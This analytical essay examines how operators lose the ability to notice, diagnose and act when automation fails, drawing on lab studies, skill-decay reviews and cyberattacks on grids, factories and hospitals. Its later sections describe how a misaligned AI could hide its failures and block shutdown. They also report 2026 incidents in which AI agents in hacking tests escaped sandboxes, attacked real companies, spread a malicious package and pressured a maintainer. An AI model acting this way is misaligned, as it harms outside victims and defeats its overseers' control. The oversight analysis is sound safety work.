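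They tested this in a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student had to say which readings they had opened and how these related to each other. Of the students who made errors, some seemed to have skipped checks, some seemed to have made the checks but could not report what they had seen, and some seemed to have followed the aid even though they could report the contradiction. Only the last is a failure of diagnosing, so the 18 errors in the first experiment may include a few such failures.

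The share of people who follow an aid's wrong diagnosis also varies widely. In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, it was 21 percent and 75 percent. People who had never seen the aid fail during training were more likely to rely on it without checking.

One finding suggests that losing practice at executing can weaken diagnosing. For the most complicated faults, fully checking the aid's diagnosis required the student to try a control action and watch its effect. Students whose aid carried out the repairs had stopped acting on the system themselves, and so were more likely to skip this step, although they still opened most of the readings.

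The group whose hand control slipped also had the fewest students who followed the wrong diagnosis, but the difference between five students and seven could easily be chance. If the pattern proved reliable, it would be good evidence that executing and noticing can erode separately.

### What an alarm for every fault hides

The experiment's ranking of the capacities is less clear than it looks in the table. An alarm announced every fault in the capsule, so the students only had to notice an error in the aid. People in real control rooms may have to notice both kinds of problem, and the students might have missed many faults in the capsule without the alarm.

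Manzey and colleagues also tested the capacities under different conditions. They tested noticing while the aid was still on, and diagnosing and executing after they had taken it away. An aid's wrong suggestions can mislead people only while they are using it. The experiment therefore shows that noticing can fail while automation is running, and that the other two capacities can be largely intact a few minutes later, when it stops. Someone whose autopilot disconnects with a loud warning needs only to diagnose and execute, but if the autopilot is quietly doing the wrong thing, they have to notice that first.

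One afternoon is also too short to show skill decay, as were Endsley and Kaber's ten-minute trials. The students had learned the task the day before and were still improving, so two hours with an aid could slow their learning but gave them little time to forget.

### Taller trees, harder falls

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a broader claim: a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls, and they base it on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

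For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and compared this with a ranking of how well people performed, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1, when more automation always goes with worse performance, to +1, when it always goes with better performance. The average τ was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 in the nine experiments that tested people after it had broken down. Five of these nine results were negative, three were at or near zero and one was positive. The −0.34 average was significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03) but would narrowly have failed a two-sided one.

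The average correlation with performance after a breakdown was much stronger, at −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose or recommended actions. The meta-analysis concluded that people become much more vulnerable once a machine starts choosing actions for them.

That conclusion rests on very little evidence. Six experiments made the comparison, but only two measured performance after a breakdown. The correlation was −0.82 in Manzey and colleagues' experiment with the space capsule and −1 in the other, which came from the same Berlin laboratory.

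The figure of −0.82 says nothing about the size of the effect. The experiment had three aids, which make three pairs. Two of the aids tied, and the most automated one was significantly worse than both, so two pairs count against automation and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, this gives

τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.82,

whether the most automated aid did slightly more harm or vastly more. Here it stands for the small slip in controlling oxygen.

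That slip occurred at a different point than the meta-analysis identified. The students whose aid recommended actions recovered as well as those whose aid only named the fault. Only the students whose aid carried out the actions got worse. This fits the idea that people get worse at whatever they stop doing. It gives no particular reason to blame automation that chooses actions.

The meta-analysis also can't rank the three capacities, because it used the main score each experiment reported, which could be the time someone took to identify a fault, the accuracy of a decision or how well they kept a system in range. It found that people with more automation had poorer situation awareness (average τ = −0.29 in 11 experiments). But it counted following a machine's wrong advice as a sign of poor awareness, so this result partly repeats the finding about noticing.

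### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that only four of these 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning think that complex workplaces differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, and that results from one therefore do not carry over to the other.

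*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports a test with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. A computer system guided the crews through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, with more automation in some conditions than in others. With more automation, the crews dealt with a failure no worse and scored higher on situation awareness.

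Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck open while the computer system that helped the crews kept working. Good help may well make it easier to deal with a stuck valve, but this doesn't show what happens when the help breaks down or gives wrong instructions. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness because it asked operators which readings were important, rather than what the readings currently were. An experienced operator might know which readings were important without having looked at the plant that day. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. With only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a real decline.

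In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and stood by their conclusion. But the point about the valve is strong, because their crews had to deal with a problem in the work, whereas Manzey's students had to notice a fault in the automation. The nuclear study is therefore weak evidence that professionals would catch a failing aid, but a better reason to doubt that results from students with a day's training apply to licensed crews.

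### What fades over months

Studies of skill decay cover much longer periods, but usually only one kind of skill at a time. For years, a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues was a standard reference. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, explains that earlier reviews like this one relied mainly on gaps of days or weeks. They also mixed factual knowledge with practical skills.

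A later version of Tatel's analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combines 1,344 results from 457 reports. Without use, accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. Someone who takes over after half a year might therefore act almost as fast as before while making noticeably more mistakes.

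These figures cover only skills that involve movement. Tatel excluded tests in which people recited the steps of a procedure or recognised the right answer. The results therefore describe executing and include no rate for noticing or diagnosing.

Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also included knowledge and covered 111 results from research relevant to workplace training. After less than a day without use, the loss was only 0.08 standard deviations. After longer gaps it ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. The small loss within a day is further reason to think that people who miss an aid's error after two hours have had a lapse of attention rather than forgotten anything.

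### Nine weeks of flight planning

Neither meta-analysis looked specifically at people who keep doing a job with a machine's help. Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation: Analysis and evaluation in flight planning*, tested this with students who learned to calculate headings, flight times and fuel use on an E6-B, a hand-held flight calculator. Everyone had to pass a practice test without errors before the experiment began. They then came in every two weeks for five sessions, and 46 of the original 59 finished.

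One group used the E6-B in every session. A second alternated between the E6-B and a tablet that did the calculations. A third used the E6-B in the first and last sessions and the tablet in the three between. From the first session to the last, the share of correct answers fell by about 40 percentage points in the third group, which had relied on the tablet, and by about 20 points in the first group, which had always worked by hand (*p* = 0.045 for the difference).

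In the last session, the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Students who had always worked by hand scored 50 percent, those who had alternated scored 47 percent, and those who had relied on the tablet scored 37 percent. But the tablet group took longer, about 10 minutes compared with 7, and found the work more demanding.

Volz's figures also allow a comparison of how each group did on its second attempt by hand, when all the students had the same amount of manual practice in earlier sessions:

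| Time since first attempt by hand | Correct, first attempt | Correct, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 73% | 53% |
| 4 weeks, with one tablet session | 75% | 45% |
| 8 weeks, with three tablet sessions | 78% | 37% |

Scores fell more after longer gaps in manual practice, and using the tablet in the meantime evidently did not maintain the skill. But no group went eight weeks without doing the task at all, so the experiment can't show whether the tablet did any harm beyond displacing practice. The students who always worked by hand never got back to their first score either, but Volz gave them no feedback, so they may have been practising their own mistakes.

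*Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Flight Planning*, the published article on this research, calls it a study of cognitive skill, but the results concern executing because the students did the machine's mostly mental work themselves. Pilots whom Volz interviewed said they make a rough estimate to check whether the computer's figure looks right. This way of noticing errors might fade along with the ability to calculate, but the experiment did not test it.

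Lubold and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how diagnosing changes over months. They retested 11 of the pilots who had been away from flying, five months after their first test. Some pilots who had accepted an air traffic control request to climb faster in the first test now declined it because they did not want to do the maths. Of the five who accepted, three got the required climb rate wrong. Pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but could not remember where to find it in the flight management computer, which would slow down diagnosis of a fault. But the researchers did not retest pilots who were still flying, and they gave nobody a hidden fault to diagnose.

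### The table of losses

| | Minutes to hours | Weeks to months | A generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Clear lapses: people miss a steady machine's failures after about 20 minutes, and 36 to 50 percent followed a wrong diagnosis | Disputed: one of three colonoscopy studies found a decline, and all three measured finding polyps, not catching the AI's errors | Empty |
| Diagnosing | No decline found after two hours with an aid | Nearly empty: signs of loss in a few pilots away from flying, with no test of automation's effect | Empty |
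| Executing | Slight decline when an aid had carried out the actions | Clear decline: half the accuracy gained in training disappears in about six and a half months without use | Empty |

An empty cell means that none of these studies measured the loss. Other researchers may have done so.

Over hours, noticing fails soonest, mostly through lapses of attention that can pass quickly. Over months, the evidence of decline is strongest for executing, perhaps only because researchers have studied it most. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied did better at hand-flying than at diagnosing some faults, which suggests a different order, but nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. Researchers also have no common scale for comparing a missed polyp, a wrong fuel calculation and a misread altimeter.

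Even the loss of manual skill over a generation is only a prediction. Shen and Tamkin's hour-long experiment with programmers comes closest to testing what people fail to learn.

### A study that would fill the gaps

To fill the middle column, researchers could train people on something like the space capsule until they reached a set standard, and test all three capacities at the start. They would then randomly assign people to five groups for several months. The first group would have an aid that only raised alarms, the second an aid that diagnosed faults, and the third an aid that carried out the repairs. The fourth would do everything by hand, and the fifth would not do the task at all, so that researchers could separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of not practising.

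The tests would have to measure each capacity separately. To test noticing, the experimenters would introduce rare faults without an alarm, some in the capsule and some in the aid. To test diagnosing, they would tell people there was a fault and ask them to explain it. To test executing, they would tell people both the fault and the remedy and ask them to carry out the remedy. Each test would need easy and hard versions to allow for differences in difficulty. Different people would take the final tests after one, three, six and twelve months, because taking them repeatedly would give people practice.

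Such a study would have to be large. At the rate reported in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, six months without practice reduces accuracy by about half a standard deviation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, researchers need about 64 people in each. With 14 in each, as in Manzey's experiment, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which would take more than a year without practice to develop.

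Software companies may be the easiest places to run a study that measures all three abilities together. They can switch off a coding agent for a day and plant errors in a copy of a program without endangering anyone. Some of the planted errors should come with a convincing but false explanation from the agent, since a misaligned system might offer one.

Filling in the generation column would take years. A training school could teach half its new students to do the job by hand first and give the other half an aid from the first day, then test both groups after they had worked for some time. The school would have to accept that some graduates might never learn to do the job alone.

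## Which capacity decides whether control is regained

The first capacity to fade is not necessarily the most dangerous one to lose. A pilot whose hand-flying has slipped may still land safely, but one who doesn't notice that the autopilot is failing may never get the chance to take over. There is a good argument for treating each of noticing, diagnosing and executing as the decisive capacity.

### The case for each capacity

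People can't start diagnosing or executing until they notice a problem, however good they are at both. Noticing late leaves them less time to do either. By the time the captain of Flight 006 disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had banked more than 45 degrees.

The argument for diagnosing is that someone who misreads a failure may make the situation worse than if they had missed it. For example, a crew that wrongly decides its instruments have broken will ignore the readings that could save it.

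Executing arguably matters most because it is the only one of the three abilities that changes what the system does. An operator can fully understand a failure and still be unable to stop it, as happened to Ukrainian grid operators in 2015.

These arguments are all sound, but they don't settle which capacity matters most, because a takeover can fail for lack of any one of them. To decide which to strengthen, people need to know how likely each is to fail, what improving it would take, and how much time they will have.

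### A simple model

If recovery requires all three, its probability is

P(recovery) = P(notice) × P(diagnose, given noticing) × P(execute, given both)

The person must also finish in time:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to execute < time before serious harm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyses human error in a similar way. Its method divides what operators do into detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. The NRC also counts the chance that a task will take longer than the time available as a separate source of failure.

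In an invented example, an operator has a 0.6 chance of noticing a failure, a 0.8 chance of diagnosing it after noticing, and a 0.9 chance of executing the response after diagnosing it. The chance of recovery is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.43, which is lower than any of the three. Training that adds 0.1 to noticing raises the chance of recovery to 0.50. Adding 0.1 to diagnosing instead raises it to 0.49, and adding 0.1 to executing raises it to 0.48.

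For equal absolute gains, improving the weakest capacity helps most, because each gain is multiplied by the chances of success at the other two. Raising the chance of noticing by 0.1 raises the chance of regaining control by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, since the operator usually handles a failure well after noticing it. The same improvement in executing adds only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048, because the operator often never reaches that stage. But raising any of the three by a tenth of its current value would help equally.

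The choice of which ability to improve also depends on how much effort each takes. Adding 0.1 to noticing helps one and a half times as much as adding 0.1 to executing, so executing is the better choice if improving noticing takes more than one and a half times the effort. A few hours in a simulator might improve someone's manual control, while no amount of training may be enough to keep them alert through a quiet night shift.

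The calculation also assumes that better noticing leaves the chances of diagnosing and executing unchanged. But the additional failures an operator notices may be subtler and harder to diagnose. If the operator could diagnose only 40 percent of them, better noticing would gain 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036, less than either alternative.

The model has another flaw, which hides the best argument for diagnosing. It treats every failed takeover as equally bad. Suppose instead that an unrepaired failure costs 100, a recovery costs nothing, and every wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair that costs 150:

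| | Chance of recovery | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.43 | 62.8 |
| Noticing raised to 0.7 | 0.50 | 56.6 |
| Diagnosing raised to 0.9 | 0.49 | 54.4 |
| Executing raised to 1.0 | 0.48 | 58.0 |

Noticing still gives the best chance of recovery, but diagnosing now reduces the average loss the most. With these chances, diagnosing becomes the better ability to improve once a wrong repair does about 23 percent more harm than leaving the failure alone. So the choice depends partly on how much harm a confident mistake can do. People can often undo a bad repair in software, but not in an aircraft close to the ground.

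### Minutes count equally

The time condition works differently from the probabilities. Suppose serious harm will follow in ten minutes, and the operator takes four minutes to notice the failure, five to diagnose it and three to execute the response. The operator does everything correctly but finishes two minutes too late. Saving two minutes at any stage would prevent the harm, so it makes sense to save them where that is easiest.

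The NRC treats both the time required and the time available as uncertain, so an operator who is fast enough on average can still run out of time. An operator who notices a failure early also has time to check more instruments before settling on a cause, which makes a correct diagnosis more likely. Multiplying the three probabilities therefore understates the value of noticing early.

### Shutting down or stabilising

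The example assumes that the operator has to diagnose the failure before acting on it. Bainbridge distinguished processes that people can shut down from those they must stabilise (keep running safely). An aircraft in flight has to be stabilised, while many machines on the ground can be stopped.

Where a process can be stopped safely and with little disruption, the operator only has to notice that something is wrong and stop the process. The chance of preventing harm therefore rises from 0.43 to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. In the ten-minute example, the operator needs seven minutes instead of twelve. Training in diagnosis no longer affects whether they prevent the harm, although someone will still need to find the fault before restarting. Adding 0.1 to the probability of noticing raises the chance of preventing harm to 0.63, while adding it to the probability of executing raises it to 0.60. Executing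 may also become easier, since pressing a stop button takes less skill than running a plant by hand.

Bainbridge went further and recommended that such processes shut down automatically. She thought manual shutdown was workable only if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. In her account, even an operator who stops the process usually does some diagnosis first. They can skip diagnosis completely only if stopping is safe whatever the fault is.

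When the process must keep running, the operator cannot postpone diagnosis in this way, because different faults need different responses. A pilot who sees the airspeed falling needs to know whether the aircraft is slowing down or the instrument is wrong. The chance of regaining control is again the full product, 0.43.

Bainbridge described a partial solution. If a failure is not too fast, an operator may be able to "buy time" with a manual response practised until it needs little thought, keeping the process safe for long enough to diagnose the fault. She added that the operator must practise often on a realistic simulator, and that the designers must understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the responses cover every category. A response learned for one kind of failure may be wrong for another. This is the strongest argument for practising manual skill, because in this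 case executing well gives people time to diagnose.

When a failure causes harm within a few seconds and without earlier warning, none of the three capacities can decide the outcome, because noticing alone can take longer than that. Bainbridge gave some nuclear reactor failures as an example and concluded that such processes need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. In less extreme cases, where the response needs more actions than a person can complete in time, she suggested automating some of them and leaving the rest to a highly practised operator.

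### What a false alarm costs

Stopping first looks attractive partly because the calculation leaves out the times when nothing was wrong. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop and *H* the net loss that stopping prevents when the failure is real. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance that the failure is real is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a real failure would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, people should stop the process when they think there is at least a 1 percent chance that something is wrong. If the two would do equal harm, people should wait until the chance is at least 50 percent, so they may need to diagnose the problem first to find out whether it is real.

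False alarms also limit how much effort should go into noticing. In the earlier signal detection example, catching eight of the ten failures instead of one meant accepting about 122 false alarms. If the operator can stop the process in 90 percent of real failures, that is about 19 needless stops for each additional disaster prevented. This tradeoff makes sense for a reactor that might melt down, but not for a delivery robot that might take the wrong street.

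Frequent false alarms can also make people worse at responding to real ones. Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators, and that deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep people alert would lead them to distrust it. The formula includes neither effect, since it assumes that earlier stops don't change how people respond to later ones.

### The Ukrainian grid, 2015

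On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The attack is a favourable test for the view that executing decides whether control is regained, because a blackout is easy to notice.

The operators noticed the attack at once. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how they watched cursors move across their screens as the intruders shut down substations. They could see what was happening and knew roughly what to do, which was to reconnect the substations. But the attackers had logged them out of their workstations and changed the passwords.

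The attackers had also prepared for the operators getting their computers back. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that the attackers had damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so even an operator with a working computer could not have closed the breakers remotely. They also erased software and cut the backup power at a control centre.

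According to E&E News, the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, and crews drove out, found the breakers that the attackers had opened and restored the power by hand within six hours. A senior US security official credited the people who "knew where to go". CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US programme on the security of industrial control systems, puts the number of affected substations at more than 50.

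This is good evidence that executing decided how quickly power returned. It is much weaker evidence about skill decay, because the companies had never fully automated their grids and nobody reported that the crews were out of practice. The recovery also depended on having switches that people could reach and operate. Without them, even skilled crews would have been as unable to restore power as the operators at their screens.

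The blackout lasted several hours, in unusually mild weather, and SANS and E-ISAC rated its effect on the Ukrainian power system as low. But Sobczak and Behr report that the companies ran the grid manually for months because they could not trust their networks. The companies had restored power by executing, but they still had to diagnose what else the attackers had touched before they could return to automatic control.

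Noticing looks more important if we include the months before the blackout. The attackers had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They had stolen passwords, studied three different control systems and prepared their attack. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the companies continually monitored the control network for intruders, and argue that such a long campaign probably gave defenders many opportunities to detect it. If anyone had noticed the attackers during those months, the blackout might not have happened. Sobczak and Behr add that the same campaign targeted at least three other Ukrainian energy companies, which prevented physical damage. They don't explain how, so we can't tell whether those companies noticed sooner or were harder to break into.

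The attack started a debate in the United States about keeping manual controls as a fallback. Tom Fanning, who ran the utility Southern Company, said the industry could still run the grid manually because it had done so before. Marty Edwards, a US security official, was more cautious. He said a company could send people to the substations in one small region, but that this would be much harder for a company spread over several states. Having more substations to visit increases the sum of the three times. If each crew needs an hour per substation, ten crews can visit 50 substations in five hours but need more than two days to visit 500, however well they know the work.

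### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, lost most of its computers to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Ransomware encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that computers began going offline around midnight and two hours passed before a worker at an operations centre in Hungary realised what was happening. He then followed a written procedure and disconnected the company's whole network.

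He did not need to know which program was responsible. In Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, Norsk Hydro's head of information security, Torstein Gimnes Are, recalls that the company had shut down the network to stop the spread before it fully knew what it was dealing with. This is the stop-first strategy in practice. The two hours show the damage that slow noticing allows, since by then the ransomware had disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs.

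The attackers had got in during December through an infected email attachment, and Hydro's antivirus software found their malicious program a few days later. By then they had a foothold elsewhere in the system, which they kept until March. Detecting the program was not enough because nobody traced it to the intruders. Better diagnosis in December could have helped more than all the manual work in March.

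Shutting down a factory can also be more dangerous than shutting down a computer network. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, told Microsoft that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause serious accidents. Some plants stopped, while others switched to manual operation.

Accounts differ on who still knew the manual work. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Molland says that some machines had been so thoroughly automated that nobody in the current workforce had ever run them by hand, which is the gap Bainbridge predicted. Retired employees came back and offered to help. But Microsoft describes the retirees as people who knew the old paper system, and BloombergQuint reports that pensioners at one plant in Magnor, Norway, helped to print and sort orders. Different plants may well have needed different help. Newspapers wrote that pensioners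 had saved Hydro, but Molland would not go that far.

Workers at many plants lacked information rather than skill. Hydro pushes hot aluminium through shaped plates called dies and has more than 50,000 of them. Software normally tells workers which die to take off the shelf. Technicians at the company's largest aluminium plant, in Pennsylvania, could still run the equipment, but without customer orders they did not know what to make. Staff asked customers to text their orders, and salespeople carried paper copies to the plant floor.

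The plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium had almost none of this trouble. Its sales manager distrusted the computer system and printed out every order on Monday mornings. The Ocean Industry Authority reports that the factory could work as normal with his ring binder of printouts. The binder preserved the information the workers needed but did not maintain anyone's manual skill.

The parts of Hydro recovered at very different speeds. Hydro's *2019*, a short company account, says that most business areas kept production close to normal with laborious manual procedures, while the division that shapes aluminium into finished parts suffered most. Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro's Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019) reports that by 5 April, 17 days after the attack, most production was at or near normal, but reporting, billing and invoicing still lagged. Most of the company worked without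 its usual computers for six to eight weeks, and it had not fully recovered by September. BloombergQuint puts the cost at more than $60 million, and Microsoft at close to $71 million.

Hydro supports the case for executing, because working by hand kept much of the company going. But P(execute, given both) depends on more than skill, which is all that training improves. People also need controls they can reach, information about what to do, and enough people to do it. Hydro's own conclusion was partly about equipment. Molland said the company had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back.

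### Paper charts in Mississippi, 2026

After a cyberattack on 19 February 2026, the University of Mississippi Medical Center (UMMC) also shut down its network first to contain the damage, then had to work by hand. In a message published by UMMC (2026), its head, Lou Ann Woodward, wrote that binders and reams of paper had replaced the computers on its wards. Some staff had learned their jobs with paper charts decades earlier, but for many others, she wrote, working on paper was "a steep learning curve".

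In *Months after UMMC cyberattack, questions persist about patient data and systems improvements*, Dilworth (2026) reports that staff worked on paper for nine days without Wi-Fi or phone lines, and that some had never worked on paper before in their careers. The centre cancelled appointments and elective surgery, and its revenue that month fell about 20 percent below budget, although managers expected to recover some of this later. An earlier attack had cut off a Vermont medical centre's electronic records for 28 days.

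Eight days after the attack, Woodward, who was in charge, wrote that the hospital had continued to provide safe care. Research on other hospitals gives reason for caution about that judgement. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked data on ransomware attacks on US hospitals to insurance claims from Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients who were already there when an attack began. Hospitals also treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Dilworth adds that the sickest patients suffered most.

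Those deaths show that what happens after the computers stop can matter a great deal, but they don't show which capacity failed. A nurse who has never used a paper chart may make mistakes in executing, and even a perfectly skilled doctor may misdiagnose a patient without access to earlier test results. Either could have happened in hospitals that practised for an outage.

Past experience of working manually may help people take back control. During a cyberattack in February 2024, more than 100 Romanian hospitals disconnected from the internet before anyone knew how bad the damage was. Some doctors said going back to paper was easier because their hospitals had only recently moved to digital systems (Tidy, 2026, *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*). This fits the argument from generations, but it is an impression, and nobody compared these hospitals with ones that had gone digital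 earlier.

The Japanese brewer Asahi had a different problem after ransomware disabled its ordering system on 29 September 2025. Its staff could do the work by hand, but not nearly enough of it. They took orders in person, by phone and by fax, which requires little skill, but shipments were only 10 percent of normal more than a month later, The Japan Times reported. In late November the company was still aiming to restore normal logistics by February, according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Asahi Aims to Restore Logistics by February Following Cyberattack* (2025). Testing whether one employee could process one order would not have revealed this problem.

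All these organisations knew they were under attack because their screens went blank, their files were unreadable or the lights went out. Cases like these will make executing look decisive, since noticing the attack took no skill. A system that quietly produces wrong results would give no such obvious sign, and many failures of that kind may never be documented.

### When the system works against its operators

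A misaligned system could deliberately make noticing, diagnosing and executing harder. In the invented example, if it lowered each chance by 0.2, the probability of recovery would fall from 0.43 to 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.17. Together, these modest-looking reductions would remove more than 60 percent of the operator's chance of success.

The Ukrainian attackers did something like this. They used real employees' passwords, which made them harder to notice. They deleted logs, which are useful for diagnosing an intrusion, and disabled the equipment that operators would have used to restore power. They also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of fake calls so that customers could not report outages, although SANS and E-ISAC think the main aim was to frustrate the customers. A misaligned AI system might have different abilities and aims from these human attackers, but the attack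 shows how an opponent can interfere with every stage of taking back control at once.

An opponent also undermines the advice to strengthen the weakest capacity, because that advice assumes the chances of succeeding with the other two will stay the same. SANS and E-ISAC expect attackers to change their methods when defenders improve, and a capable misaligned system might do the same. If operators got better at noticing its mistakes, it could put more effort into blocking their response. Operators therefore need some protection for all three capacities against such a system, even where the arithmetic for a failing system would favour strengthening only one.

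The system's own reports also become poor evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that something is wrong. An honest but imperfect system reports that all is well 95 percent of the time when it is, and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. After such a report, the chance of trouble falls to about 3 percent. A system that hides its failures might report that all is well 95 percent of the time either way, so the chance of trouble after its report is still 10 percent. An operator who treats the two systems alike will be far too confident about the second.

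This affects diagnosing most, because people usually diagnose a system using its logs, displays and explanations. It therefore strengthens the case for stopping the system first wherever that is safe, because someone who stops it at the first serious doubt does not have to work out whether its explanation is true. But they need a way to stop the system that it can't block, just as the Ukrainian crews needed breakers that worked without the hijacked computers.

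CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US cybersecurity agency's account of the attack, recommends that organisations prepare and rehearse plans for running or shutting down a process safely, on the assumption that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This advice fits misaligned systems well. A drill in which the computers simply shut down does not test that assumption, so a better drill would keep the screens on and have them show false readings.

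A misaligned system still has to be diagnosed after it is stopped. Michael Assante, one of the specialists who analysed the Ukrainian attack, asked how a utility could know that no malicious software remained in its equipment. Anyone who stops an AI system they suspect of misalignment will face a similar question before restarting it. They will have more time to answer it than during the emergency, but if they miss the problem, they will hand control back to a misaligned system.

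## What incidents with AI agents show

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its AI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reported their own incidents. In each case, an AI agent doing a practice hacking exercise had acted against real companies or people.

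These incidents caused no obvious disruption, unlike the attacks on Norsk Hydro and the Mississippi hospital. They are therefore better evidence of how people find out that an agent is doing something its operators did not intend, and of how well people can explain it afterwards.

### Four break-ins with nobody watching

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026. In September, it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four incidents happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a security testing firm, built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but in fact they did.

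In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. One of the systems that installed it leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it broke into an unrelated company's systems instead. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

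Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough for somebody to step in, but nobody did. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and had found the first three incidents by the next day. The earliest of these dated from April and had gone unnoticed for roughly three to four months. Anthropic found the fourth, from January, only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. By the end of July, it had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

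Nobody seems to have had the job of following the runs live, so this delay did not come from faded skill, and the incidents can't show whether automation erodes noticing. They look more like complacency in an organisation than in a person. Anthropic and Irregular both relied on the test machines being sealed off, and Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections more carefully, or monitoring the runs live, would have exposed the problem sooner.

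After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring about Anthropic's own records, but few organisations could run such a search, and one that keeps no record of what its agents do could not run it at all. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the evidence, so the typical delay in noticing an incident is probably longer than these cases suggest.

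### An alert after three days

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much faster discovery. AISI ran hacking exercises with seven models over 122 runs, and deliberately gave the models internet access to see everything they could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

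The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines, long before they could explain the agent's behaviour. They had some luck in getting the alert, which came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing in place to watch the agents as they worked.

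| | What ended the activity | What nobody could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | No person intervened, and the model carried on after recognising that the company was real | Copied user data, and deleted records unless the company had backups |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour; the session later timed out | The package had run on 15 outside systems |
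| Research model | The model recognised a real company and stopped | Files it had already downloaded |
| AISI's tests | Staff ended all runs | Messages already sent to real people |

Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But PyPI's removal of the package did not alert Anthropic, and Mythos 5 was preparing another one when its session ended.

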